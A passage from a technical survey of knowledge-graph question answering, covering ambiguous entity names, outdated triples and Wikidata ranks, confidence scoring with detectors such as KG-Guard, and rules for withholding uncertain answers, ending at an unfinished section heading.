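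The benchmark tests ambiguous names but not the other kinds of ambiguity, some of which appear in its supposedly unambiguous half. One question there is which actors have appeared in at least three Quentin Tarantino films. GPT-5's response included the caveat that the answer depends on whether the two volumes of *Kill Bill* count as one film, and its stricter list omits Uma Thurman.

Its gold answers are also less certain for ambiguous names. Annotators approved about 91 per cent of a sample from each half, but for ambiguous questions they checked only that each meaning of the name led to at least one correct answer, not that the answer lists were right.

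### Telling ambiguity from ignorance

A system that lacks a fact can search for it or abstain. Neither is a good response to "Who are the directors of Northgate?" if the graph has complete lists of directors for two companies that match the name. More facts about the companies would not reveal which one the user meant, and "unknown" would hide two correct lists. The system would need to learn which company was meant from the user, or perhaps from earlier in the conversation.

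The difficulty is that ambiguity and ignorance can look alike. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives several different names, it may be guessing, or it may be switching between readings. Nan and colleagues try to tell these apart by having a second model read all ten answers. They first measure how much the answers vary, using entropy:

U = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

P(v) is the share of the ten answers that gave the name v. U is zero when all ten agree. The second model examines only questions with U above 0.89 and attributes the variation in answers to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both.

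With base-2 logarithms, which the paper's examples imply, U is 1 when ten answers split five–five between two names and 0.88 when they split seven–three. If a model named Cole seven times and Ruiz three times, its answers would therefore not be examined. The method can detect only ambiguity that remains when the model answers. If the linker had already chosen Northgate Holdings, all ten answers would probably be Cole and U would be zero.

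Nan and colleagues tested the labels by clarifying each question and measuring how far the entropy fell. It should fall most where ambiguity caused it.

| Label | AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 37.1% | 42.1% | 67.1% | 27.7% |
| Both | 28.1% | 32.3% | 53.8% | 23.8% |
| Knowledge gap | 24.3% | 30.2% | 51.7% | 23.7% |

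The order is as expected in every column, but the differences are modest, with only four points between the top and bottom rows for GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA. Clarifying a question also helped when the label was "knowledge gap". Either many labels are wrong or a clearer question helps a model use what it knows. The experiment has no true labels to compare against, so it can't show which explanation is right.

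Supplying missing knowledge had a larger effect on GPT-4o. On physics questions where its answers varied a lot, its accuracy rose from 30 to 72 per cent after a web search for the concept that the second model had identified as missing. Llama 3 8B improved only from 28 to 35 per cent.

### Choosing whether to search, ask or reason

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to choose its own remedy, either searching for more documents, asking the user to clarify, or reasoning step by step. The benchmark has 650 cases from five datasets: 250 with missing documents, 250 with ambiguous questions, and 150 in which the documents contain the answer but a model failed to work it out.

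The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the problem correctly in 55 per cent of cases, followed by GPT-4o with 49 per cent. Llama 3 70B scored 41 per cent, little better than the 38 per cent a model would get by always identifying the question as the problem. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Most of the models classified cases as ambiguous too often. GPT-4o identified 76 per cent of the ambiguous cases but only 19 per cent of those with missing documents. When it classified a case as ambiguous, it was right 41 per cent of the time, so more than half of its requests for clarification would have been unnecessary.

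Poor retrieval can cause a system to ask for clarification. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks for the best yoga class in New York. The retrieved documents are about London, so the model may ask, "Are you referring to London?" A system with the wrong triples could likewise ask a user who typed "Northgate Ltd" whether they meant Northgate Holdings. This question would waste time and could persuade an unsure user to accept the wrong company.

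They have the model write a follow-up question before deciding whether to ask the user, run a search or reason further. If the model can't easily classify the follow-up, it receives a made-up answer and tries to produce a different one. For "Which city are you referring to?", it can replace New York with London, so only the user can answer. For a question with a single factual answer, it tends to repeat what it was given, which suggests that a search is needed. A follow-up that rephrases the original question suggests that the model needs to reason further. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 49 to 61 per cent.

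In the Northgate case, the system should ask the user which of the two Northgates they mean, but it should look up the directors of Northgate Ltd in the graph, because there is only one correct list.

### One clarifying question or several answers

When a question really is ambiguous, a system can ask which reading the user intends or answer each reading under its own label. For Northgate, separate answers seem better:

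- Northgate Ltd: Ana Ruiz, Tom Berg, Li Wen
- Northgate Holdings: Dana Cole

The user gets the right list without another exchange, and learns from the labels that there are two companies if they didn't already know. Listing every answer becomes unwieldy when a question has many readings, and some questions in *DEEPAMBIGQA* have as many as 14 with different answers. A clarifying question is also safer when the system is about to act on the answer, for example by sending a contract to the directors, because it can't act on both lists.

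A system could also answer only the most likely reading. Let p be the probability that this reading is right, c the harm from answering the wrong one, and q the harm from interrupting the user. Guessing has an expected harm of (1 − p)c, so asking is better when (1 − p)c > q. If nine in ten users who type "Northgate" mean Northgate Ltd, asking is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than ten times as much harm as an interruption. Separate lists avoid most of both harms if they are short.

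There is little direct evidence on how to set these costs. The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't measure how often real people ignore a question, misunderstand it or give up, because GPT-4o played the user and supplied the clarifications.

A knowledge graph can make some clarifying questions unnecessary. The system can run the same query for every entity that fits the name, as the program behind *DEEPAMBIGQA* does, and compare the results. If both Northgate companies have the same registered address, a user who asks for the address needs no clarification. If the results differ, the graph can supply details that tell the companies apart, such as their full names and locations. A third Northgate that has no node in the graph will be missing from both the results and the clarifying question, so the user also needs a way to answer "neither of these".

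## Outdated evidence

A system that identifies the right company can still return a director who has left. For example, the triple for Paul Shaw has the right person, relation and company, but it is out of date because he has resigned.

### When a fact holds and when the graph records it

Every triple involves two periods. Valid time is the period in which the fact holds in the world, and recorded time is the period in which the graph contains it. With invented dates, Shaw's triple looks like this:

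| | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Valid time: Shaw is a director | 1 May 2019 | 31 January 2026 |
| Recorded time: the graph has the triple | 10 June 2019 | No end |

Freebase kept both kinds of date. Google's *Data Dumps* describes a file of 63 million deleted Freebase triples, each with the times it was created and deleted. One of them, the name of a Mexican restaurant called La Casa Rosa, was in the graph from February 2007 to September 2010. Those are recorded times, so they don't show when the restaurant opened or closed. Another sample on the same page is a rate of 4.5 per cent dated February 2001, where the date is part of the fact itself.

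A stale triple such as Shaw's produces an answer with a valid answer path, so checking the answer against the same graph doesn't reveal the error. To detect it, the system needs information missing from the triple, such as an end date or a newer source.

### Dates and ranks in Wikidata

Wikidata's editors can attach qualifiers to a statement, including a start time and an end time, which together give its valid time. Each statement also has one of three ranks, which Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* explains as follows:

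- **Normal** is the default and implies no judgement about whether the value is accurate or current.
- **Preferred** marks the most current value, or the one that best represents consensus. In a list of a city's mayors, it belongs to the current mayor.
- **Deprecated** marks errors, such as the claim that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos.

When somebody retires, divorces or loses an election, Wikidata's *Help:Deprecation* tells editors to add an end time to the statement rather than deprecate it, because a statement that a former mayor held office is not an error.

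Simple queries return only the "best" statements, which are the preferred ones if there are any and otherwise all the normal ones. When an office changes hands, the result therefore depends on editors updating the ranks. In Wikimedia's *[Story] Sort statements (within property group) at least by rank*, an editor describes adding a new mayor of Washington, marking her as preferred and setting her predecessor back to normal. If nobody marks a preferred value, the query returns past and present mayors together. Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value* calls this the most likely fault when a property that should have one best value has several. If an editor adds the new mayor at normal rank and leaves the old one preferred, the query returns only the old one. An editor on Wikimedia's issue tracker complained that most new users don't notice ranks.

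A more careful query can use the end times directly. This one asks for the mayor of Berlin:

```
SELECT ?mayor WHERE {
  wd:Q64 p:P6 ?st .
  ?st ps:P6 ?mayor .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?st pq:P582 ?end }
  MINUS { ?st wikibase:rank wikibase:DeprecatedRank }
}
```

The query keeps every statement that has no end time (P582) and is not deprecated. A similar query for Northgate would still return Shaw, because his triple has no end date. A missing end date can mean that the fact still holds or that nobody has recorded its end. Under the closed-world assumption, such a query treats a missing end date as evidence that the fact still holds.

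### How dates disappear before the model answers

Even when editors have entered the dates, a system can lose them. Wikidata's simplified "truthy" export contains only the best statements and, according to Wikimedia's documentation, leaves out ranks, references and qualifiers, including the dates. A retriever built on it can't distinguish a former mayor from the current one if both have normal rank. The full export keeps everything, including deprecated statements, according to Wikimedia's *RDF binding*. A developer who uses it without reading the ranks will therefore let in known errors.

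Graphs that software extracts from text have the same problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it extraction loss in *A2RAG*. Extraction programs are designed to produce clean triples, so they tend to drop conditions, thresholds and dates that don't fit. In one example, a document permits Bank A to make high-leverage trades in Region X as long as daily volatility stays below 2.0 per cent. The graph keeps only (Bank A, permitted_in, Region X). Similarly, "Paul Shaw, a director until January 2026" could become the triple already in the Northgate graph.

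Their system, also called A2RAG, uses the graph mainly to find relevant passages in the source text. It starts with the triples next to the entities in the question, then looks for short connecting paths, and reads the source text only if neither is enough. In tests with GPT-4o mini on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several documents, it finished 58 per cent at the first stage and needed the source text for 13 per cent. This order is a weakness when facts are stale. Shaw's triple appears to answer the question, so the system would probably stop before it reached the text with the date.

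The researchers also deleted 40 per cent of the graph's nodes and their links. The share of the needed evidence found in the top five results fell from 73.6 to 59.7 per cent for A2RAG and from 67.5 to 44.5 per cent for a graph-based alternative. A plain text search stayed at about 58 per cent. This is good evidence that source text helps when parts of a graph are missing. It is weaker evidence about lost dates, because the test removed whole nodes rather than qualifiers.

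Ranking can also place an outdated fact above the newer one when the store contains both. *SAGE* (2026), which covers graphs that serve as a model's long-term memory, describes a question about a man's latest health status. His health had changed from "Excellent" to "Poor", but the retriever ranked an older change, from "Good" to "Excellent", above it, and the model answered "Highly Positive".

### When the model's memory is newer than the evidence

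A model trained after Shaw's resignation might have learned that he had left, but experiments suggest that it would often still answer "Shaw" if the evidence named him.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then gave the model one genuine but outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, a Qwen model switched to a wrong answer on 37 per cent of 51 questions and a Llama model on 30 per cent of 53. When they added an instruction that included the words "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", the rates rose to 75 and 66 per cent.

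That instruction resembles a grounding instruction, the usual defence against invented answers, so this defence may make outdated evidence more harmful. Better knowledge did not protect the model either, as GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. These results come from documents rather than knowledge graph triples, but a bare triple gives a model even fewer signs of its age.

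In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) ran a similar test with a knowledge graph. Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps each Wikidata question fixed and changes only the triples in the prompt, so any change in the score comes from the triples. The prompt contains either the correct triples, the correct triples minus one on the answer path, triples with wrong answers in place of the right ones, or the right and wrong triples together.

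Of the questions that the models answered correctly from memory, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B still got only 8 per cent right and Llama 3.1 8B 12 per cent when the prompt contained a wrong triple, although the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. Across all questions with wrong triples, Qwen gave a wrong answer 69 per cent of the time and Llama 26 per cent, because Llama abstained far more often.

GRACE's wrong triples are artificial, and some are implausible. The inserted answer is "George Washington" in 15 per cent of them. A real stale triple, such as one that names a former director, gives a much more believable answer, so models may well follow real stale triples at least as often as GRACE's artificial ones.

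The result may differ when a prompt contains both the old and the new fact. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) reports that models, especially larger ones, tend to answer from memory when a prompt contains both supporting and conflicting evidence. Relying on memory helps only if the memory is newer than the old fact.

### When the evidence is newer than the model's memory

It is also common for the model's memory to be older than the evidence. Ahmed and colleagues found that models correctly answered nearly all questions about medical guidance that had changed long ago, but did worse on recent changes, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87 per cent and GPT-4o 76 per cent. Given a current document, the open models followed it in 97 to 100 per cent of trials. Following the evidence is therefore useful when the graph is newer than the model's memory, but harmful when it is older.

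A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a fact has changed since the model was trained. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) used dated Wikidata histories to build 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. The study tested how well various signals separate changed facts from unchanged ones, measured as the probability that a changed fact gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. Existing methods based on uncertainty, consistency or correctness achieved 0.49 to 0.56 across six models. A small classifier trained on the models' internal activations achieved 0.80 to 0.93.

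A system could use that classifier to decide when not to rely on the model's memory, but the classifier doesn't detect whether the graph is current. It also needs the model's activations, which commercial services generally don't provide. A model's memory can contain both the old and new versions of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies models that have learned the new version but still answer with the old one.

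### Telling a model when a fact stopped being true

Adding dates to the prompt only slightly helps models avoid outdated evidence. In 50 of their cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed each model the same old evidence twice, once with a current date on which it was still valid and once with a later date. With dates alone, models changed their answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when this end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

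In a knowledge graph, a start date and today's date are not enough to stop a model from using an expired triple. A model that reads "Paul Shaw, director since 2019" would probably still name him as director, but a large model probably would not if the entry read "director from May 2019 to January 2026". It is safer still to have the database remove expired triples before the model reads them.

### A benchmark built from real changes

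Most tests of incomplete graphs delete triples at random, which creates gaps but not stale facts. If a researcher deletes Tom Berg's triple, the graph no longer has an answer for him. When Li Wen replaces Shaw, an outdated graph lacks Li Wen and still contains Shaw, who looks like a good answer. Random deletion also removes old facts, which have had years to appear in a language model's training data.

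In *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* (2025; published at AAAI 2026), Liu, Shao and colleagues built IKGWQ, a test set of 200 questions based on real changes. They took entities from WebQSP and CWQ questions, fetched their current Wikipedia descriptions, and had a language model write questions about facts that were missing or outdated in Freebase. People then filtered, rewrote and annotated the questions. In 162 of them the graph lacks a relation, and in the other 38 it lacks an entity, as with Li Wen.

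The table compares the results with those on CWQ and WebQSP after 40 per cent of the triples on the answer paths were randomly deleted. All methods used DeepSeek-V3, and the figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Real changes | CWQ, 40% deleted | WebQSP, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, direct answer | 28.5 | 50.1 | 68.8 |
| Memory, step-by-step reasoning | 51.0 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
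| Think-on-Graph | 46.5 | 52.0 | 70.2 |
| Paths-over-Graph | 27.5 | 55.9 | 78.0 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 49.5 | 60.4 | 78.1 |
| Debate over Mixed-knowledge | 84.5 | 62.0 | 81.7 |

With random deletion, the best of the three older graph systems beat answering from memory by 6 points on CWQ and 9 on WebQSP. On real changes, none of them beat step-by-step reasoning from memory. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on text much newer than Freebase, so the graph added little and may have misled it.

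The last system in the table has one agent search the graph and another search Wikipedia, while a third judges between their answers. It beats the next-best method in the table by only 2 to 4 points when the missing facts are old, but by 33.5 points on real changes. Much of that lead must come from Wikipedia, which none of the other systems read and which was also the source of the questions. The result is therefore better evidence for consulting a newer source than for having agents debate.

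The dataset is small, and the published breakdown doesn't give the number of questions for which Freebase still contains an old answer. The scores also don't distinguish a stale answer from any other wrong one, so they don't show how often a system would name someone like Shaw.

### Benchmarks that rest on a frozen graph

WebQSP and CWQ, which supply much of the evidence on over-selection and missing facts, use Freebase. Google's *Announcement* (2014) scheduled Freebase to become read-only on 31 March 2015. Douglas (2016), in *So long and thanks for all the data!*, announced the shutdown of its APIs on 2 May 2016 and left the data available for download. Freebase's facts are therefore about a year older than the 2016 date that papers often associate with it.

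The graph and the gold answers in these benchmarks share the same outdated facts, as in WebQSP's question about the president of Peru. Scores on WebQSP and CWQ therefore can't show whether a system copes with stale facts, and they penalise systems that use more recent knowledge from training or live search. They still measure how well a model reads a graph, especially for questions whose answers don't change. Questions whose answers do change would be fairer if "now" were replaced with a date in early 2015.

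### Which relations need attention

How much any of this matters depends on the relation:

| Kind of relation | Examples | What a system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Birthplace, author of a novel | Almost nothing, apart from corrections |
| Measured from time to time | Population, number of students | The year of the measurement |
| Changes hands | Director, mayor, head coach, owner, spouse | End dates, and a check against a newer source |
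| Changes constantly | Share price, exchange rate | A live source for every answer |

The correct answer also depends on the date in the question. Shaw is a correct answer to "Who were the directors of Northgate Ltd in 2020?", so deleting his triple would cause an error. A graph that keeps history needs both the old triple and its dates.

### Filtering by date

A date filter keeps a triple when start ≤ t < end, where t is the date the question asks about. The filter is exact when the dates are right, and it takes almost no computation. End dates are harder to get. *REAL* (2026) describes a graph that fills them in automatically for relations that have one value at a time. When a new value arrives, the system ends the old one on the date the new one starts. This would work for Northgate's chief executive but not for its directors, because a company can have several directors at once, and Li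 Wen's arrival doesn't imply that Shaw has left.

### Weighting by freshness

Without end dates, a system can estimate how likely a triple is to be still true. If a relation changes on average h times a year, and somebody last confirmed the triple t years ago, a simple estimate is

P(still true) = exp(−ht)

Suppose that directors serve four years on average, so h = 0.25, and that somebody last checked Northgate's board two years ago. Each director is still there with probability exp(−0.5) = 0.61. If departures are independent, all three are still there with probability 0.22. For a birthplace, h is near zero and the probability stays near 1. The formula assumes a constant rate of change, so it doesn't fit offices that change hands at scheduled elections well.

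Pham and Tran's method offers a way to use such an estimate. Their system scores answers from the graph and from the model's memory, then adjusts the graph's answers according to π, the share of cases in which the graph is right:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

Here logit p means log(p / (1 − p)), P is the original score, and π₀ is the share in the training data, 0.25 in their case. An answer with a score of 0.4 rises to 0.76 if π is 0.61 and to 0.995 if π is 0.99. A developer could set π low for directors and high for birthplaces, though Pham and Tran tested one value for a whole system, not one for each relation.

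On GRACE, where one prompt in four had fully correct triples, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, against 29.4 for the best alternative. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The method needs a model that can already answer some questions on the subject correctly. On legal questions about housing, where the model's own answers were mostly wrong, the system scored 2.0, against 11.4 for simply reading the evidence. It would probably do similarly poorly on a private graph.

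Freshness weighting also can't single out Shaw. If somebody last checked the entries for Ruiz, Berg and Shaw on the same day, all three get the same weight. Using the start date instead would be worse, because it would give the least weight to whoever had served longest.

Weighting works better when the system has both old and new evidence to choose from. Ahmed and colleagues gave a ranking program one current and two outdated documents for each question and had it rank them by date as well as relevance. The share of correct answers that the evidence overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move the outdated documents up the ranking. The Northgate graph has no newer triple to promote.

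### Checking a live source

A company register would show both that Shaw had left and that Li Wen had joined. Checking it is the only remedy here that corrects both errors, but each check takes time and may cost money, so a system has to choose which facts to verify. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could check only 20 per cent of questions. Their classifier found 63 per cent of the model's stale facts, a baseline based on how volatile each relation is found 49 per cent, and the model's uncertainty about its first word found 45 per cent. The volatility baseline is the easiest to adapt to a graph because it needs no access to the model, and a system using it would check directors before birthplaces.

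Public knowledge graphs are not updated in real time. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (2025) notes that Wikidata can lag behind events, particularly obscure ones, because it has far fewer contributors than social media.

*EA-Graph* (2026), a design for software that writes code, is stricter. It labels each fact separately for the quality of its evidence and for whether the source has changed since extraction. If any fact on the path is stale, the system refuses the query, however good the original evidence was, and lists what it needs to rebuild. Shaw's triple would correctly be labeled well supported but stale. The method depends on detecting changes in the source, which is easy for a code file but harder for a company's board.

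### Adding an "as of" date

If a system can't check whether a fact is still current, it can at least state the age of its data. This is easy with Wikidata's exports because each has a header with the date it was produced, as MediaWiki's *Wikibase/Indexing/RDF Dump Format* shows. The wording has to be accurate, though. Suppose the Northgate system uses a copy of the graph made on 1 March 2026. "As of 1 March 2026, the directors were Ruiz, Berg and Shaw" is false, because Shaw left in January and the graph wasn't updated. "According to a database copied on 1 March 2026" is true, but it doesn't show that anyone had checked the board recently.

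The date somebody last confirmed the fact would be more informative, but many graphs don't store it. The "last modified" date of a Wikidata item is a poor substitute because it changes even when an editor only corrects a spelling or adds a photograph. If an answer depends on several triples, the system should give the oldest confirmation date among the triples that can change. A recent confirmation of a director's home town doesn't help if nobody has checked for three years whether she is still a director.

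## Scoring each answer and deciding when to withhold it

A system that states the age of its data may still be unable to identify which names in its answer are right. One remedy is to give each name a confidence score, meant to track how likely it is to be correct, and withhold names that score too low.

### Where a score can come from

The simplest source of a score is repetition. SelfCheckGPT (2023) asks a model the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. Sawczyn and colleagues adapted it to knowledge graphs by counting how many of five or ten sampled answers include a given entity. If Ana Ruiz appears in nine lists out of ten, she scores 0.9. The idea is that a model without the necessary knowledge often gives incompatible answers to the same question, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains.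 But a mistake with a stable cause recurs across samples. The extractor would read Paul Shaw's outdated triple the same way each time, so he would probably score close to 1.

A second language model can also act as a judge. It reads the question, the subgraph and the proposed names, and marks each name right or wrong. This takes one extra call instead of ten, but a judge that sees only the subgraph would not catch Shaw either.

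A classifier trained on earlier mistakes takes even less compute to run. It learns what the graph tends to look like around right and wrong answers, then scores new answers without calling a language model.

Whatever its source, a score is calibrated if it matches how often answers with that score are correct, so answers scored at 0.8 should be right 80 per cent of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate this with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70 per cent of the days when the forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain.

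Calibration alone does not make a score useful. About 28 per cent of the names that Llama-4-Scout returned on CWQ were correct. A detector that gave every name a score of 0.28 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish correct names from incorrect ones.

### How KG-Guard scores a name

KG-Guard is a classifier of this kind. For each question it works through five steps:

1. A text encoder turns the question, the node names and the relation names into vectors of 1,024 numbers each.
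2. KG-Guard adds two learned marks to every node. One records whether the question mentions the node, and the other whether the extractor returned it.
3. It adds a virtual question node, which holds the question's vector, and links it in both directions to the entities that the question mentions.
4. In a process called message passing, each node updates its vector with information from its neighbours, giving more weight to the neighbours that training has shown to matter. KG-Guard does this twice, so information can travel two links.
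5. A small network combines the final vector of each returned node with the question's vector and outputs the probability that the name is wrong. One minus this number is the confidence score.

In the Northgate graph, the company is marked as a question node, and Ruiz, Shaw and Cole are marked as answer nodes. Ivo Petrov has no node, so KG-Guard cannot score him. Cole may be hard to catch because the linker kept both companies, so her node, like Ruiz's, is one "director of" link from a marked company, and only the company's name differs.

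Removing the graph from KG-Guard and leaving only the question lowered F1 by 11.4 points on WebQSP, 4.6 on CWQ and 2.0 on PUGG. The virtual question node by itself contributed only about half a point on average.

KG-Guard must be trained on labelled mistakes. Sawczyn and colleagues took the labels from the benchmarks' gold sets, so the detector also learns the faults in those sets. They trained a separate detector for each combination of retriever and answering model. A company with a private graph would therefore have to label a sample of its own system's answers.

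### How well the detectors work

The table gives F1 scores for detecting wrong names. Precision is the share of flagged names that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong names that the detector flags. All the answers came from Llama-4-Scout.

| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Text classifier (RoBERTa), fine-tuned | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
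| GPT-5-mini as judge | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout as judge | 41.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| Calling every name wrong | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

The last row shows why F1 misleads here. If a share w of the names is wrong, a detector that flags everything has a precision of w and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2w / (1 + w)

On CWQ, where w is 0.717, a detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.835. This detector is useless because it would delete every answer, yet on PUGG its F1 is within a point of KG-Guard's. F1 can also make a detector look worse than it is. On WebQSP, flagging names at random scored 49.6 and the Llama-4-Scout judge scored 41.0, although the judge was right about 61 per cent of the names and random flagging was right about only half.

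A fairer measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all cut-offs. Calling every name wrong scores 49, 72 and 72 on the three benchmarks, and KG-Guard scores 91, 94 and 90. KG-Guard also beats SelfCheckGPT on PUGG by this measure, although SelfCheckGPT had the higher F1 there. On WebQSP, SelfCheckGPT scores only 53, so how often a name recurred barely predicted whether it was right.

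The judges missed many errors. GPT-5-mini flagged 45 per cent of the wrong names on WebQSP, 77 per cent on CWQ and 71 per cent on PUGG. Llama-4-Scout, which was judging its own answers, flagged 28, 45 and 44 per cent respectively. Of the names the judges flagged, 80 to 97 per cent were wrong.

KG-Guard has the opposite weakness. Its recall and accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one in ten correct names on WebQSP, a third on CWQ and more than half on PUGG. Moving the cut-off would reduce these false alarms, but KG-Guard would then miss more errors.

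The ranking also depends on the system that produced the answers. When Sawczyn and colleagues switched to a pipeline with a model fine-tuned to pick answers, GPT-5-mini came first on all three benchmarks, with F1 scores of 86, 88 and 91, compared with 77, 86 and 87 for KG-Guard. The newest models of late 2026 may well be better judges than GPT-5-mini, so the reason to use a small classifier is partly its low cost.

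### Sending flagged names back to the model

Sawczyn and colleagues used KG-Guard in a correction loop as well as to delete names. If KG-Guard flags any name, the system shows Llama-4-Scout the question, the subgraph, its last answer and the flagged names, and asks it to answer again. The loop stops when KG-Guard flags nothing or after five rounds.

| | F1 before | F1 after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
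|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 59.5 | 72.5 | 42.8 | 60.4 |
| CWQ | 57.2 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 68.8 |
| PUGG | 53.1 | 67.2 | 45.3 | 62.3 |

F1 rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points. Most of the gain came in the first round, and a substantial share of questions still had a flagged name after the fifth round. Precision rose more than recall, so the loop was better at removing wrong names than at finding missing ones.

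The loop cannot recover an answer the retriever missed, because every round uses the same subgraph. If KG-Guard flagged Cole, the model might replace her with Tom Berg, but it could not add Li Wen.

That limit makes one score puzzling. Only 39.9 per cent of the CWQ test questions had a gold answer in the subgraph, yet exact match reached 68.8. Either the researchers excluded the other questions or they counted "unknown" as correct when no gold answer was available, and the paper does not specify which. In the second case, part of the gain could come from the model answering "unknown" after a flag, which is useful but different from finding the right answer.

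### The rule for withholding a name

Suppose that showing a correct name earns 1 point, showing a wrong one costs c points, and withholding a name earns 0. If a name has probability p of being correct, the expected value of showing it is

p − (1 − p)c

This is positive when p(1 + c) > c, so the system should show the name only if

p > c / (1 + c)

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the general rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. If a wrong name does as much harm as a correct one does good, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If it does three times as much harm, c is 3 and the threshold is 0.75.

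The scores below are invented. They assume that repeated sampling has also produced Tom Berg, whom the extractor first left out.

| Name | Score | Expected value, c = 1 | Decision, c = 1 | Expected value, c = 3 | Decision, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | 0.95 | 0.9 | Show | 0.8 | Show |
| Paul Shaw | 0.90 | 0.8 | Show | 0.6 | Show |
| Tom Berg | 0.70 | 0.4 | Show | −0.2 | Withhold |
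| Dana Cole | 0.60 | 0.2 | Show | −0.6 | Withhold |
| Ivo Petrov | 0.15 | −0.7 | Withhold | −2.4 | Withhold |

With c = 3, the expected total for Ruiz and Shaw is 1.4 points. The actual total is −2, because Shaw has left the board. Showing all five names would have lost 7 points, so the rule still helped, but it could not correct Shaw's score, which was too high. Li Wen is not in the table because no sample included that name.

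The rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability. The average gap between KG-Guard's confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.023 on CWQ, 0.045 on PUGG and 0.084 on WebQSP, where it was slightly overconfident. These errors are small for most thresholds, but they are averages over all kinds of question, measured against gold sets that share the graph's outdated facts. A detector with a small average gap could still be far too confident about current directors.

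The score must also be higher, on average, for correct answers than for wrong ones. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) proves that withholding low-scoring answers raises the accuracy of the rest if and only if passing the threshold is positively correlated with being correct. A developer can check this on a few hundred labelled answers before the system starts withholding any.

### Withholding one name or declining the question

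A system can abstain on a single entity, by leaving Cole off the list, or on the whole question, by returning "unknown". If every name falls below the threshold, leaving them all off has the same result as abstaining on the whole question.

The two decisions differ when the names share a cause of error. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the linker picked the company the user meant and, if it did, a 95 per cent chance that each listed director is correct. Each name has a probability of 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. With c = 3, the system would withhold them all, although the graph may hold a completely correct list. Asking the user which company they meant would resolve that doubt for all the names at once.

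In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) builds this choice into the model. His system answers if it has everything it needs, asks if the user could supply what is missing, and declines if nobody in the conversation could. In his example, someone who has been in their job for fourteen months asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. A system finds the right law, which requires two years of service, but wrongly says yes without asking how long the person has worked there.

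Baidya trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on examples labelled with one of the three actions. The examples included facts from a knowledge graph, with placeholder nodes for details a user would have to provide. The trained model declined 58.1 per cent of the questions it should have, up from 13.3 per cent, and its rate of hallucinated answers fell from 42.7 to 33.8 per cent. Its average F1 over the three actions was 55.6 per cent, against 35.3 per cent for the best of three systems without this training.

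One of the untrained systems had better retrieval than the basic version and checked its own answers, but it hallucinated more, at 51.7 per cent. Prompts had a clear effect in another study, so Baidya goes too far in concluding that only training can teach a model when not to answer.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With a search tool, the models answered 68.8 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5 per cent without one. But the share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly abstained fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent, according to the paper, although its own figures for the nine models average 53.6 per cent without search. Much of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from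 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

The search results mattered more. Models abstained on 16 to 20 per cent of unanswerable questions when the search found only documents that seemed to support an answer, and on 89 to 99 per cent when it found only documents suggesting that the question had no answer. Such documents made up only 13 to 22 per cent of what the models retrieved for these questions. A knowledge graph probably supplies even fewer signs that a question has no answer, since most graphs store only positive facts.

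Telling six of the models that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50.2 to 60.2 per cent, and showing them examples raised it to 63.4 per cent. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4 per cent to 69.9 per cent with the instruction and 69.6 per cent with the examples.

### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

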